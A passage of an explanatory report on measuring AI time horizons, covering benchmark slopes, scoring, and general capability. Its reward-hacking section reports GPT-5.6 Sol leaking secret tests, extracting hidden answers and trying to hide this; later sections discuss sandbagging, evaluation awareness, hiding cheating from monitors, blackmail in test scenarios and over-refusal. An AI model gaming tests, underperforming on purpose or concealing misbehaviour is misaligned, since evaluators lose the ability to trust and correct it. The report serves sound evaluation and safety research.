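A horizon loses most of its meaning when the slope is this shallow. In the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon was 24 minutes, or a fifth as long. With β = 0.25, dividing the same log-odds of 1.386 by the slope gives about 5.5 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 1/47 as long, or just over two and a half minutes. The same curve predicts a 20% success rate on tasks that take people 93 hours. A user who hears "two hours" would not expect the system to fail about a fifth of the tasks that people finish in three minutes, or to complete a fifth of those that take people more than two working weeks.

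A shallow slope also magnifies small errors in the estimated success rate. If the system's true success rate on two-hour tasks is 55% instead of 50%, its horizon is 26% longer at a slope of 0.6 but 74% longer at 0.25. METR could reasonably have set its cutoff somewhat above or below 0.25.

Video length was a weak predictor of whether a model could answer questions about the video. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. To check whether this was because long videos contain more irrelevant footage, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success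 rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. METR suspected that a question about an hour-long video doesn't require many more steps than one about a short clip.

Price also failed to predict difficulty for OpenAI's o1 on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid. The model did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs, which surprised METR because the work resembles METR's own tasks. Kwa still had no explanation in January 2026, although he thought price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours.

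However, neither case tested human time directly. Viewers can skip through a video, so searching an hour-long recording may take a few minutes, and a price depends on urgency and bargaining as well as hours of work. METR could not find measured human times for the video questions. The results are a good reason not to use video length or price in place of human time, but they don't show that human time would have failed as a measure of difficulty.

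The slope can also change as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the questions that take people longer seemed harder for GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model answers nearly everything, its few remaining failures may come from faulty questions or odd gaps in its knowledge, and have little to do with how long the questions take people.

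LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, had a much steeper slope than METR's suite. For the slopes to match, its hard puzzles would have to take people about 40 times as long as its easy ones, but Kwa estimated that they take only five times as long (40 minutes versus 8). METR suspected that the hard puzzles are difficult for reasons besides length. A steep slope therefore shows that human time correlates with difficulty in that collection, but not that length makes the tasks hard.

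### Computer use and cybersecurity in 2026

The gap in computer use appeared to close within a year. OSWorld tests AIs on ordinary desktop computer tasks. On its revised version, OSWorld-Verified, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks in July 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. But the median task takes a person only about two minutes, so an AI can score high and still have quite a short time horizon.

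*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the AI has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and react to a message that arrives partway through. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older tasks but completed 20.6% of the new ones. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev lists a later run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.34%.

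The slope, which METR could only assume in 2025, can be roughly estimated from the two scores for Claude Opus 4.8. The log-odds of success fall from about 1.62 to −1.35 while the median human time rises 48-fold, or about 5.6 doublings. If all tasks in each collection had the median length, the slope would be about 0.53 per doubling and the 50% horizon about 17 minutes. METR's estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks was 12 hours, more than 40 times as long. On this crude calculation, computer use is still about as far behind software as it was in 2025, and the near-perfect scores on the old benchmark were misleading.

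The new tasks are harder in ways besides length, so the slope may be too steep. The designers included hidden information and changing circumstances, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for AI agents. The failures have changed since the first OSWorld study. The agents now handle the controls well, but they lose track of instructions and guess when they should ask the user.

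Time horizons in cybersecurity are much closer to METR's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's 80% figure for the slightly later Claude Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes. AISI limits every attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, which lowers the scores but keeps models comparable.

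In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for models released since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

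The human timing data behind these figures are about as limited as METR's. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The results therefore can't show how quickly its success rate would fall on longer tasks, or whether the assumption behind the scale still holds for such a model. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

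### Text-based work in ordinary jobs

The largest test outside software and exams is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to turn these into concrete assignments. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation gave 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

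Of the answers, 60% passed, but task length made little difference. When human time rose tenfold, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. METR's slope is per doubling of human time, and on that scale the drop is about 0.08, a third of METR's cut-off.

The slope also varied with the type of job. Longer tasks were significantly harder in 11 of the 22 job families, with the steepest decline in personal care. In the other 11, including healthcare and legal work, Mertens and colleagues found no clear relation between length and difficulty. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, so they were hard for reasons other than length.

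The overall curve gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. Neither number usefully describes these models, most of which were weaker than GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours on METR's tasks.

Doubling times are equally misleading. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the feasible task length doubled every 2.7 months, which looks faster than METR's trend. But they warn that a tiny improvement shifts the horizon a long way when the curve is nearly flat, and they prefer to report the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If the log-odds had improved at the same rate on tasks with METR's usual slope of 0.6, the doubling time would have been about a year and a half. Doubling times can therefore be compared between two domains only if the domains have similar slopes.

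Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their curve is flatter than METR's. Their survey has no tasks that last only seconds, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data left its slope almost unchanged. Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, but the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Fitting each model separately didn't produce slopes as steep as METR's. They thought the more likely reason was that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while much of the work in their survey is open-ended.

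Subject matter alone can't explain the shallow slope, because computing and mathematical jobs in the survey had almost the same slope as the whole sample. The format of the survey probably matters more. Each assignment contained all the necessary information in roughly 150 words, and the model replied in at most 700. A report may take a person a week because they have to collect data and talk to colleagues, but the assignment already included the results of that work. The model only had to write a short text, whether the original job took an hour or a week. METR similarly suspects that the number of steps in video tasks doesn't grow with the length of the video. Raters also judged how acceptable an answer looked without using it, so they could have missed errors that a program would catch.

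The survey is therefore weak evidence that long projects in these occupations are almost as easy for AI as short ones. It is better evidence that the time a task takes people can stop predicting AI's success once researchers reduce the work to a self-contained question.

### The test for a new domain

Before anyone quotes a time horizon in a new domain, researchers have to show that human time predicts AI failure there. They need to time people on the same tasks the AI gets, in the same format, and the tasks must span a wide range of lengths. They also need results for each task, or at least for each band of lengths, from several AI systems that neither fail nearly every task nor solve nearly every one. If most of the fitted slopes are below roughly 0.25, a horizon is the wrong measure. If they are steeper, researchers can fit a flexible curve like Nguyen and Fithian's to check whether a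 doubling means the same thing along the whole scale.

Borrowing the slope from software can give misleading results. METR tried this on LiveCodeBench, where it knew the real slope. Assuming a slope of 0.6 made OpenAI's o4-mini look much better than earlier models, although its horizon was only somewhat longer. METR's 2025 figure for OSWorld relied on the same assumption.

AI can do well at work that fails the test. Models did well on hour-long videos and on most assignments in the MIT survey, and a success rate describes those results better than a number of hours. For robotics, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that some other property of a task might predict difficulty better than human time. Persuasion has a more basic problem, because an attempt to change someone's mind has no natural length.

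## How attempts are run and scored, and how models distort the score

Before METR counts an attempt as a success or failure in a model's time horizon, it has to decide what tools the model gets, how long it may work, what counts as success, and how to treat a correct result reached by cheating. The decision about cheating can matter more than all the others. Depending on that decision, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or more than 270.

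### From launch to score

METR starts by connecting the new model to a scaffold. In ReAct, one of the simplest scaffolds, the model writes out some reasoning, issues a command, reads the output and repeats this until it submits an answer. Others, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are products that the companies sell to programmers. METR tries the model on a small "dev set" of tasks, picks a scaffold, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability, a step called elicitation. It then scores the model on a separate, larger test set, because tuning the scaffold on the scored tasks could raise the score without making the model better at anything else.

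METR then launches the six runs per task, around 1,000 in total. A run ends when the model submits its answer or reaches a limit on tokens or time. The runs should take about a day, but equipment fails and some tasks need repair, so the process takes at least one to two weeks. METR also checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, because a run that stops at the token limit is weak evidence of whether the model could have finished the task.

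After automatic scoring, language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the tested model may have cheated, and METR's staff look for more by hand. Several people read the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score.

### What a pass leaves out

The scoring program usually checks only what exists at the end of a run, such as a file, an answer or code that has to pass tests. Suppose the task is to repair a program. One model finds the fault and fixes it. Another tries 30 changes until the tests pass, deletes a log file it had no reason to touch, and tells the user it checked the program on data it never opened. If both repaired programs pass the same tests, both runs count as successes and affect the horizon equally.

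A run that gets one detail wrong scores the same as one that never got started, though an employer would care about the difference. Human reviewers catch some of what the scoring program misses, but they concentrate on flagged runs and look for cheating. They may never see a careless run or a false report to the user, so honesty needs separate tests.

### Whether people would use the code

METR has compared automatic scores with human judgement twice. In the first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source software projects, and METR's staff reviewed the code. Four of the solutions they reviewed had passed the tests, but none of those four was good enough to add to its project. Four is a very small sample. Even if 35% of such solutions were acceptable, there would be an 18% chance of finding none among four.

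The later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is much stronger. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model proposes a code change, known as a pull request (PR), and an automatic grader tests it. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts, and these four did not know who or what had written the changes. The changes came from five models and covered 95 of the problems.

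The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted at the time. They accepted only 68% of these, so good code often fails a second review. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the automatic scores (standard error 2.7 points). The gap was 35 points without the adjustment. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project.

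Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke a different part of the program or didn't fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of these serious faults in its passing code. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Scores were still about half the automatic ones.

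The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because each had a single attempt and could not respond to criticism, whereas a human programmer normally can. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems and does not claim to have found a limit on the models' ability. But METR favored the models in one way by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which projects normally require. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not apply to current models.

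It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but when METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

A gap of this size would shorten a time horizon considerably. The system in the earlier example had a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. If human reviewers lowered its success rate on two-hour tasks from 50% to 26%, and the log-odds fell equally at every task length, its horizon would be about 36 minutes. This is only a rough guide to METR's own suite, because the human solutions changed 17 lines on average in the SWE-bench sample and more than 500 in the first study.

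Human grading matters even more when no test can show whether the work is good. Newsroom America reports that models designed AI evaluations for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

However, agents are becoming more useful for some work. OpenAI put its agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks at only 23% in March 2026, half the October rate. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models, a difference that one overall rate would not show.

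### Reward hacking and GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also pass a test without doing the task, through reward hacking. This means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples on its own tasks. A year later, reward hacking prevented METR from giving a leading model a usable time horizon.

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the ReAct scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it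 then tried to hide what it had done.

METR calculated the horizon under three different rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the first figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and below Claude Mythos Preview's. The last figure is nearly seven working weeks.

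The gap is so wide because a few long tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon. For example, a model might make six runs at one of these tasks, succeeding honestly in two, failing honestly in one and cheating in three. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards those runs and 83% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats on all six, the rate is either 0% or 100%, and discarding the runs leaves no data for the task. Discarding runs left no data for several of Sol's most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row reaches 11,400 hours.

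METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and the horizon contributed very little to its judgement of what Sol could do. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

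### Ability, obedience and usefulness

The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the horizon is for. Someone who wants to give Sol work and use the results should count cheating as failure. A program that passes its tests only because the model found the answers is useless to a customer whose problem has no answer file.

None of the rules cleanly measures ability. When a model copies the answer, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore underestimate the model, while counting it as a success credits the model with engineering it didn't do. Finding the exploit is a real skill that a security team might want to measure, but the time a human needs for the original task doesn't indicate how hard the exploit was to find.

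Discarding the runs in which a model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on its honest runs. But models probably cheat more often when they are stuck. If so, discarding these runs removes attempts that would mostly have failed, which makes the measured horizon too long.

The cheating rate is a better indicator of whether the model follows instructions than any of the three horizons. METR's usual rule combines ability and obedience in one number, so a model with an 11-hour horizon could be one that follows the rules but fails longer tasks, or a more able one that often breaks the rules. Publishing the horizon under all three rules, as METR did for Sol, at least shows how much the horizon depends on cheating.

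The combination also complicates comparisons between companies, because their models cheat at very different rates. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* summarises tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. If METR's tasks offered similar temptations, its usual rule would lower the horizons of Grok and Gemini much more than Claude's.

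METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of CheatBench, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, at 0.8%. But in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi warned its users to worry about reward hacking and sandbagging, and thought it very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. Both could be right, since Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and everyday requests are often much vaguer.

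These figures include only detected cheating. If a model cheats and nobody notices, METR records the run as an ordinary success. Mazeika worries that training may inadvertently teach models to hide their cheating from monitors. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR said it could become more concerned if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

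### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, lowers a model's measured horizon. If the system with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 spoiled a random fifth of its successful runs, its measured success rate would reach 50% at about 67 minutes instead of 120. That drop of almost half would still fall within the factor of two that METR's confidence intervals have historically allowed, so nobody could detect the sandbagging from the horizon alone.

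Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can raise or lower its measured time horizon. A model that recognises a test might look for the scoring program, which raises the horizon if nobody notices the cheating. It might also follow the rules more carefully than usual, or sandbag (deliberately underperform). Even if its score stays the same, the model may behave differently at work than it did in the test.

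Models have been fairly good at recognising tests since at least 2025. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge whether prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. METR could see this because OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting. OpenAI also said it had avoided training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions there. Reading the chain of thought can expose a plan to sandbag only if the model writes the plan there.

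In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute tested ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify the sandbaggers. Studying the models' answers did not work, because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated a weaker model. Probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, were more promising, but other behaviours the first team had trained into the models could make the probes inaccurate.

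Further training was the most effective way to recover hidden ability. A single correct demonstration was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance, whereas changing the prompts did not work reliably. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The institute still recommended this training to auditors, because an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do does not need to prove that it was hiding anything.

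Researchers had taught these models to sandbag, and a model that learned to do so by itself might resist the same methods. The result still exposes a weakness in METR's routine elicitation, which it describes as choosing a scaffold and correcting spurious failures. These steps are closer to the prompting that proved unreliable than to the training that worked. Training a closed model on the test tasks would also require the developer's help.

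### When a horizon is a lower bound

An honest success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may reflect an unsuitable scaffold, too small a token budget or an unwilling model rather than inability. A horizon is therefore often a reasonable lower bound on what the model could do on similar tasks with better elicitation. This holds only if METR's reviewers catch nearly all the cheating, the model hasn't memorised the solutions, and the suite has enough long tasks to show where success falls to 50%. Even then, the lower end of the confidence interval, which is five hours for Sol, is a safer bound than the estimate itself.

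Undetected cheating and memorised answers undermine this reasoning because they cause failures to be scored as successes. A horizon based on automatic tests can also overstate the length of tasks on which a model produces usable work. Half the passing code in METR's study would not have satisfied the code's maintainers, even though the models had not necessarily cheated.

A horizon longer than the tasks in the suite can be misleading even if every success is honest. Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of one-minute tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 32 hours. If the model succeeded on only 90% of the one-minute tasks, the curve would be flatter and would not reach 50% until about 385 hours. The model would be worse at short tasks and no better at long ones, yet its estimated horizon would be 12 times as long. A model that sandbagged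 only on short tasks could lengthen its horizon in the same way.

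## Whether engineering scores reveal a general ability

The best argument for treating a time horizon as a measure of more than engineering skill is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If one underlying ability explains this, an engineering test also indirectly measures everything else that depends on that ability, perhaps including persuasion and deception. Benchmark scores contain strong evidence of something like a general ability. But newer models are better at most things, which makes scores correlate even when the abilities behind them are unrelated, and hardly any of the benchmarks test persuasion or deception.

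### The general factor

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Correlations were almost as high between benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks from the same field.

Factor analysis summarises many such correlations at once. It takes a table of each model's score on each benchmark and estimates a few unseen quantities, called factors, that could produce the pattern of scores. The first factor accounts for as much of the shared variation as a single quantity can, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. When nearly every benchmark has a high loading on the first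 factor and the later ones explain little more of the variation, researchers call the first a general factor. Many studies instead use principal component analysis, a similar method that works with weighted sums of the scores and doesn't separate variation the benchmarks share from variation specific to each.

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study human intelligence. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores. It accounts for more in language models. Ilić and Gignac put it at 66% in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), though they thought the similarity of their tests may plausibly have inflated the figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, which it describes as partly a limitation of current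 testing, since many benchmarks measure the same thing.

The first principal component can account for most of the variance in a set of benchmarks even when each benchmark predicts the others only moderately well. If every pair of k benchmarks has a correlation of r, the component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the total variance. With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, that is 73%, yet each benchmark explains only 49% (0.7²) of the variance in any other. If a model scores one standard deviation above average on one benchmark, the best guess for its score on another is 0.7 standard deviations above average. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, there is about a one in six chance that the model is below average on that second benchmark.

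### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turned the general factor into a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks. Its formula closely resembles METR's:

log(s / (1 − s)) = α (C − D)

Here, s is the model's expected score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the published scores, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. METR's formula uses the logarithm of human time in place of D. Nguyen and Fithian point out that having no outside unit lets Epoch combine very different benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

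Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what is lost when a single number summarizes a model's benchmark scores. The first principal component explained about half the variance, and the second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models with a high value on the second component were good at operating computers and completing office tasks, but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

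The post offers two possible explanations for a strong general factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

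The distinction matters for abilities nobody has tested. In the deep world, a longer time horizon would also be a sign of better persuasion, whereas in the contingent world persuasion would improve only if developers trained it or something close to it. Claudiness also fits the earlier objection that training on the suite's subjects can lengthen a horizon without improving much else.

### When two abilities only share a calendar

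Two abilities that both improve over time will correlate even if they are unrelated. For example, if developers released two models a year, and each new model scored higher than the last on both engineering and persuasion, the two sets of scores would correlate whether or not engineering skill helps with persuasion.

| Model | Year | Engineering | Persuasion | Engineering, relative to the year's average | Persuasion, relative to the year's average |
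|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 25 | 35 | +5 | +5 |
| B | 2023 | 15 | 25 | −5 | −5 |
| C | 2024 | 45 | 35 | +5 | −5 |
| D | 2024 | 35 | 45 | −5 | +5 |
| E | 2025 | 65 | 55 | +5 | +5 |
| F | 2025 | 55 | 45 | −5 | −5 |
| G | 2026 | 85 | 55 | +5 | −5 |
| H | 2026 | 75 | 65 | −5 | +5 |

The correlation of 0.89 between the raw scores is weaker evidence of a common ability than it looks, because the correlation in the last two columns is exactly zero. The model with the higher engineering score each year has the higher persuasion score in 2023 and 2025 and the lower one in 2024 and 2026. Once a model's release year is known, its engineering score does not help predict its persuasion score.

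METR's horizons are especially prone to this problem because they cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 onwards. Epoch AI uses them as its example, since models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

Two studies removed the time trend from real scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77% with this adjustment. The adjusted scores still had an average correlation of 0.71, but only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks.

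The other study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, with scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting). Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had decided in advance to count a drop of at least 15 percentage points as substantial, and this drop was 14.9. The 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33, so the estimate is too imprecise to determine how much of the factor is a time trend. With one row per model, the drop was 24 points. Zhu adapted the method from Ryan Kearns, who had adjusted an older leaderboard for model size and found that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

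A general factor therefore remains after the adjustment in both studies, and the invented table exaggerates the problem for abilities of this kind. The adjustment may even remove too much. Later models have better data and training methods, and if these improve a real general ability, subtracting the time trend removes some of that ability too.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64%. But the 64% comes from only four models, and in Zhu's much larger and later sample, the first component accounted for 79%.

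### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Zhu also tested more directly whether one score can stand in for another. Four of the benchmarks are meant to resemble paid professional work or work with software tools. Zhu left out one of these at a time and predicted each model's score on it. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance. The model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors extracted from those benchmarks explained 81%.

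This is the strongest evidence here for treating an engineering score as a sign of general ability, because the predictions were tested on scores not used to make them and were much more accurate than predictions based on date alone. It supports using a general index to guess how a model will do on a new test of office work. But when each work benchmark was left out, the other three were still among the 11 predictors, and Zhu did not test leaving out all four. A single engineering score would also predict less well than an average of 11 benchmarks.

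No such test exists for persuasion or deception, because the data contain no scores for either. The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's first component test science questions, competition mathematics, programming, common-sense puzzles, games and computer-aided design. Zhu's 12 benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts, following instructions, and the four work benchmarks. Of all these, τ²-Bench comes closest to testing social ability, because its agents have to complete a task while talking to a user. It stood somewhat apart from the others, forming its own branch when Zhu grouped similar benchmarks. But a single benchmark is weak evidence, and helping a customer is very different from persuading someone who resists.

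In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models and 56 capability and safety benchmarks, an unusually wide set. They sorted the benchmarks into 11 concepts, which include reasoning, knowledge, bias, privacy and refusal but not persuasion or deception. To keep the work affordable and automatic, they excluded benchmarks that need human graders or more than one exchange with the model, which rules out most realistic tests of persuasion or deception. METR's suites lack persuasion and deception tasks for similar reasons.

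Benchmarks may also agree partly because they share a format. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks agreed more closely if they used the same kind of scoring, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, and that this mattered more than whether they tested the same concept. So an engineering score might predict success in other automatically checked work better than success in work with people.

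### Safety scores and general capability

Safety benchmarks give a partial view of how models perform outside the usual subjects. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were the first to check systematically which safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They ran a principal component analysis on 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks. The first component explained about 71% of the variance, and they used each model's score on it as a measure of general capability. They then correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer.

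| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers in conversation that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
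| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks in the same study had an average correlation of 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA follow general capability at least as closely as capability tests follow one another. Both mostly require knowledge, ETHICS of moral norms and TruthfulQA of facts. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice, and more capable models did worse on them.

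Ren and colleagues describe these negative results as low correlations because nobody could use them to pass off capability as safety. But with a correlation of −0.67, capability scores predict a model's sycophancy about as well as one capability benchmark predicts another, only in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues also warn against trusting the distinction between knowledge and propensity without measuring. The result can depend even on the choice of formula. For calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and another had 0.20.

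Later work has mostly confirmed that safety scores don't rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues found that ethics benchmarks rank models much as capability benchmarks do, while scores for privacy and for avoiding unsafe behaviour fall as capability rises. Refusal scores followed neither pattern. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that score well on tests of harmful requests usually score poorly on tests of harmless ones.

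Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models acting as agents. A score for general knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at multi-step customer service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Both correlations are rough estimates because they come from only about 20 models. For example, two safety benchmarks seemed to conflict among the paper's first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models.

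These studies rule out one simple version of the broad reading, in which a more capable model is also safer or more honest. They show less about the abilities to persuade and deceive, which could closely follow general capability even though the tendency to use them does not. A model that never blackmails anyone in a test may still be able to do it well, and a sycophantic model isn't necessarily persuasive.

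### Whether capability has equal units

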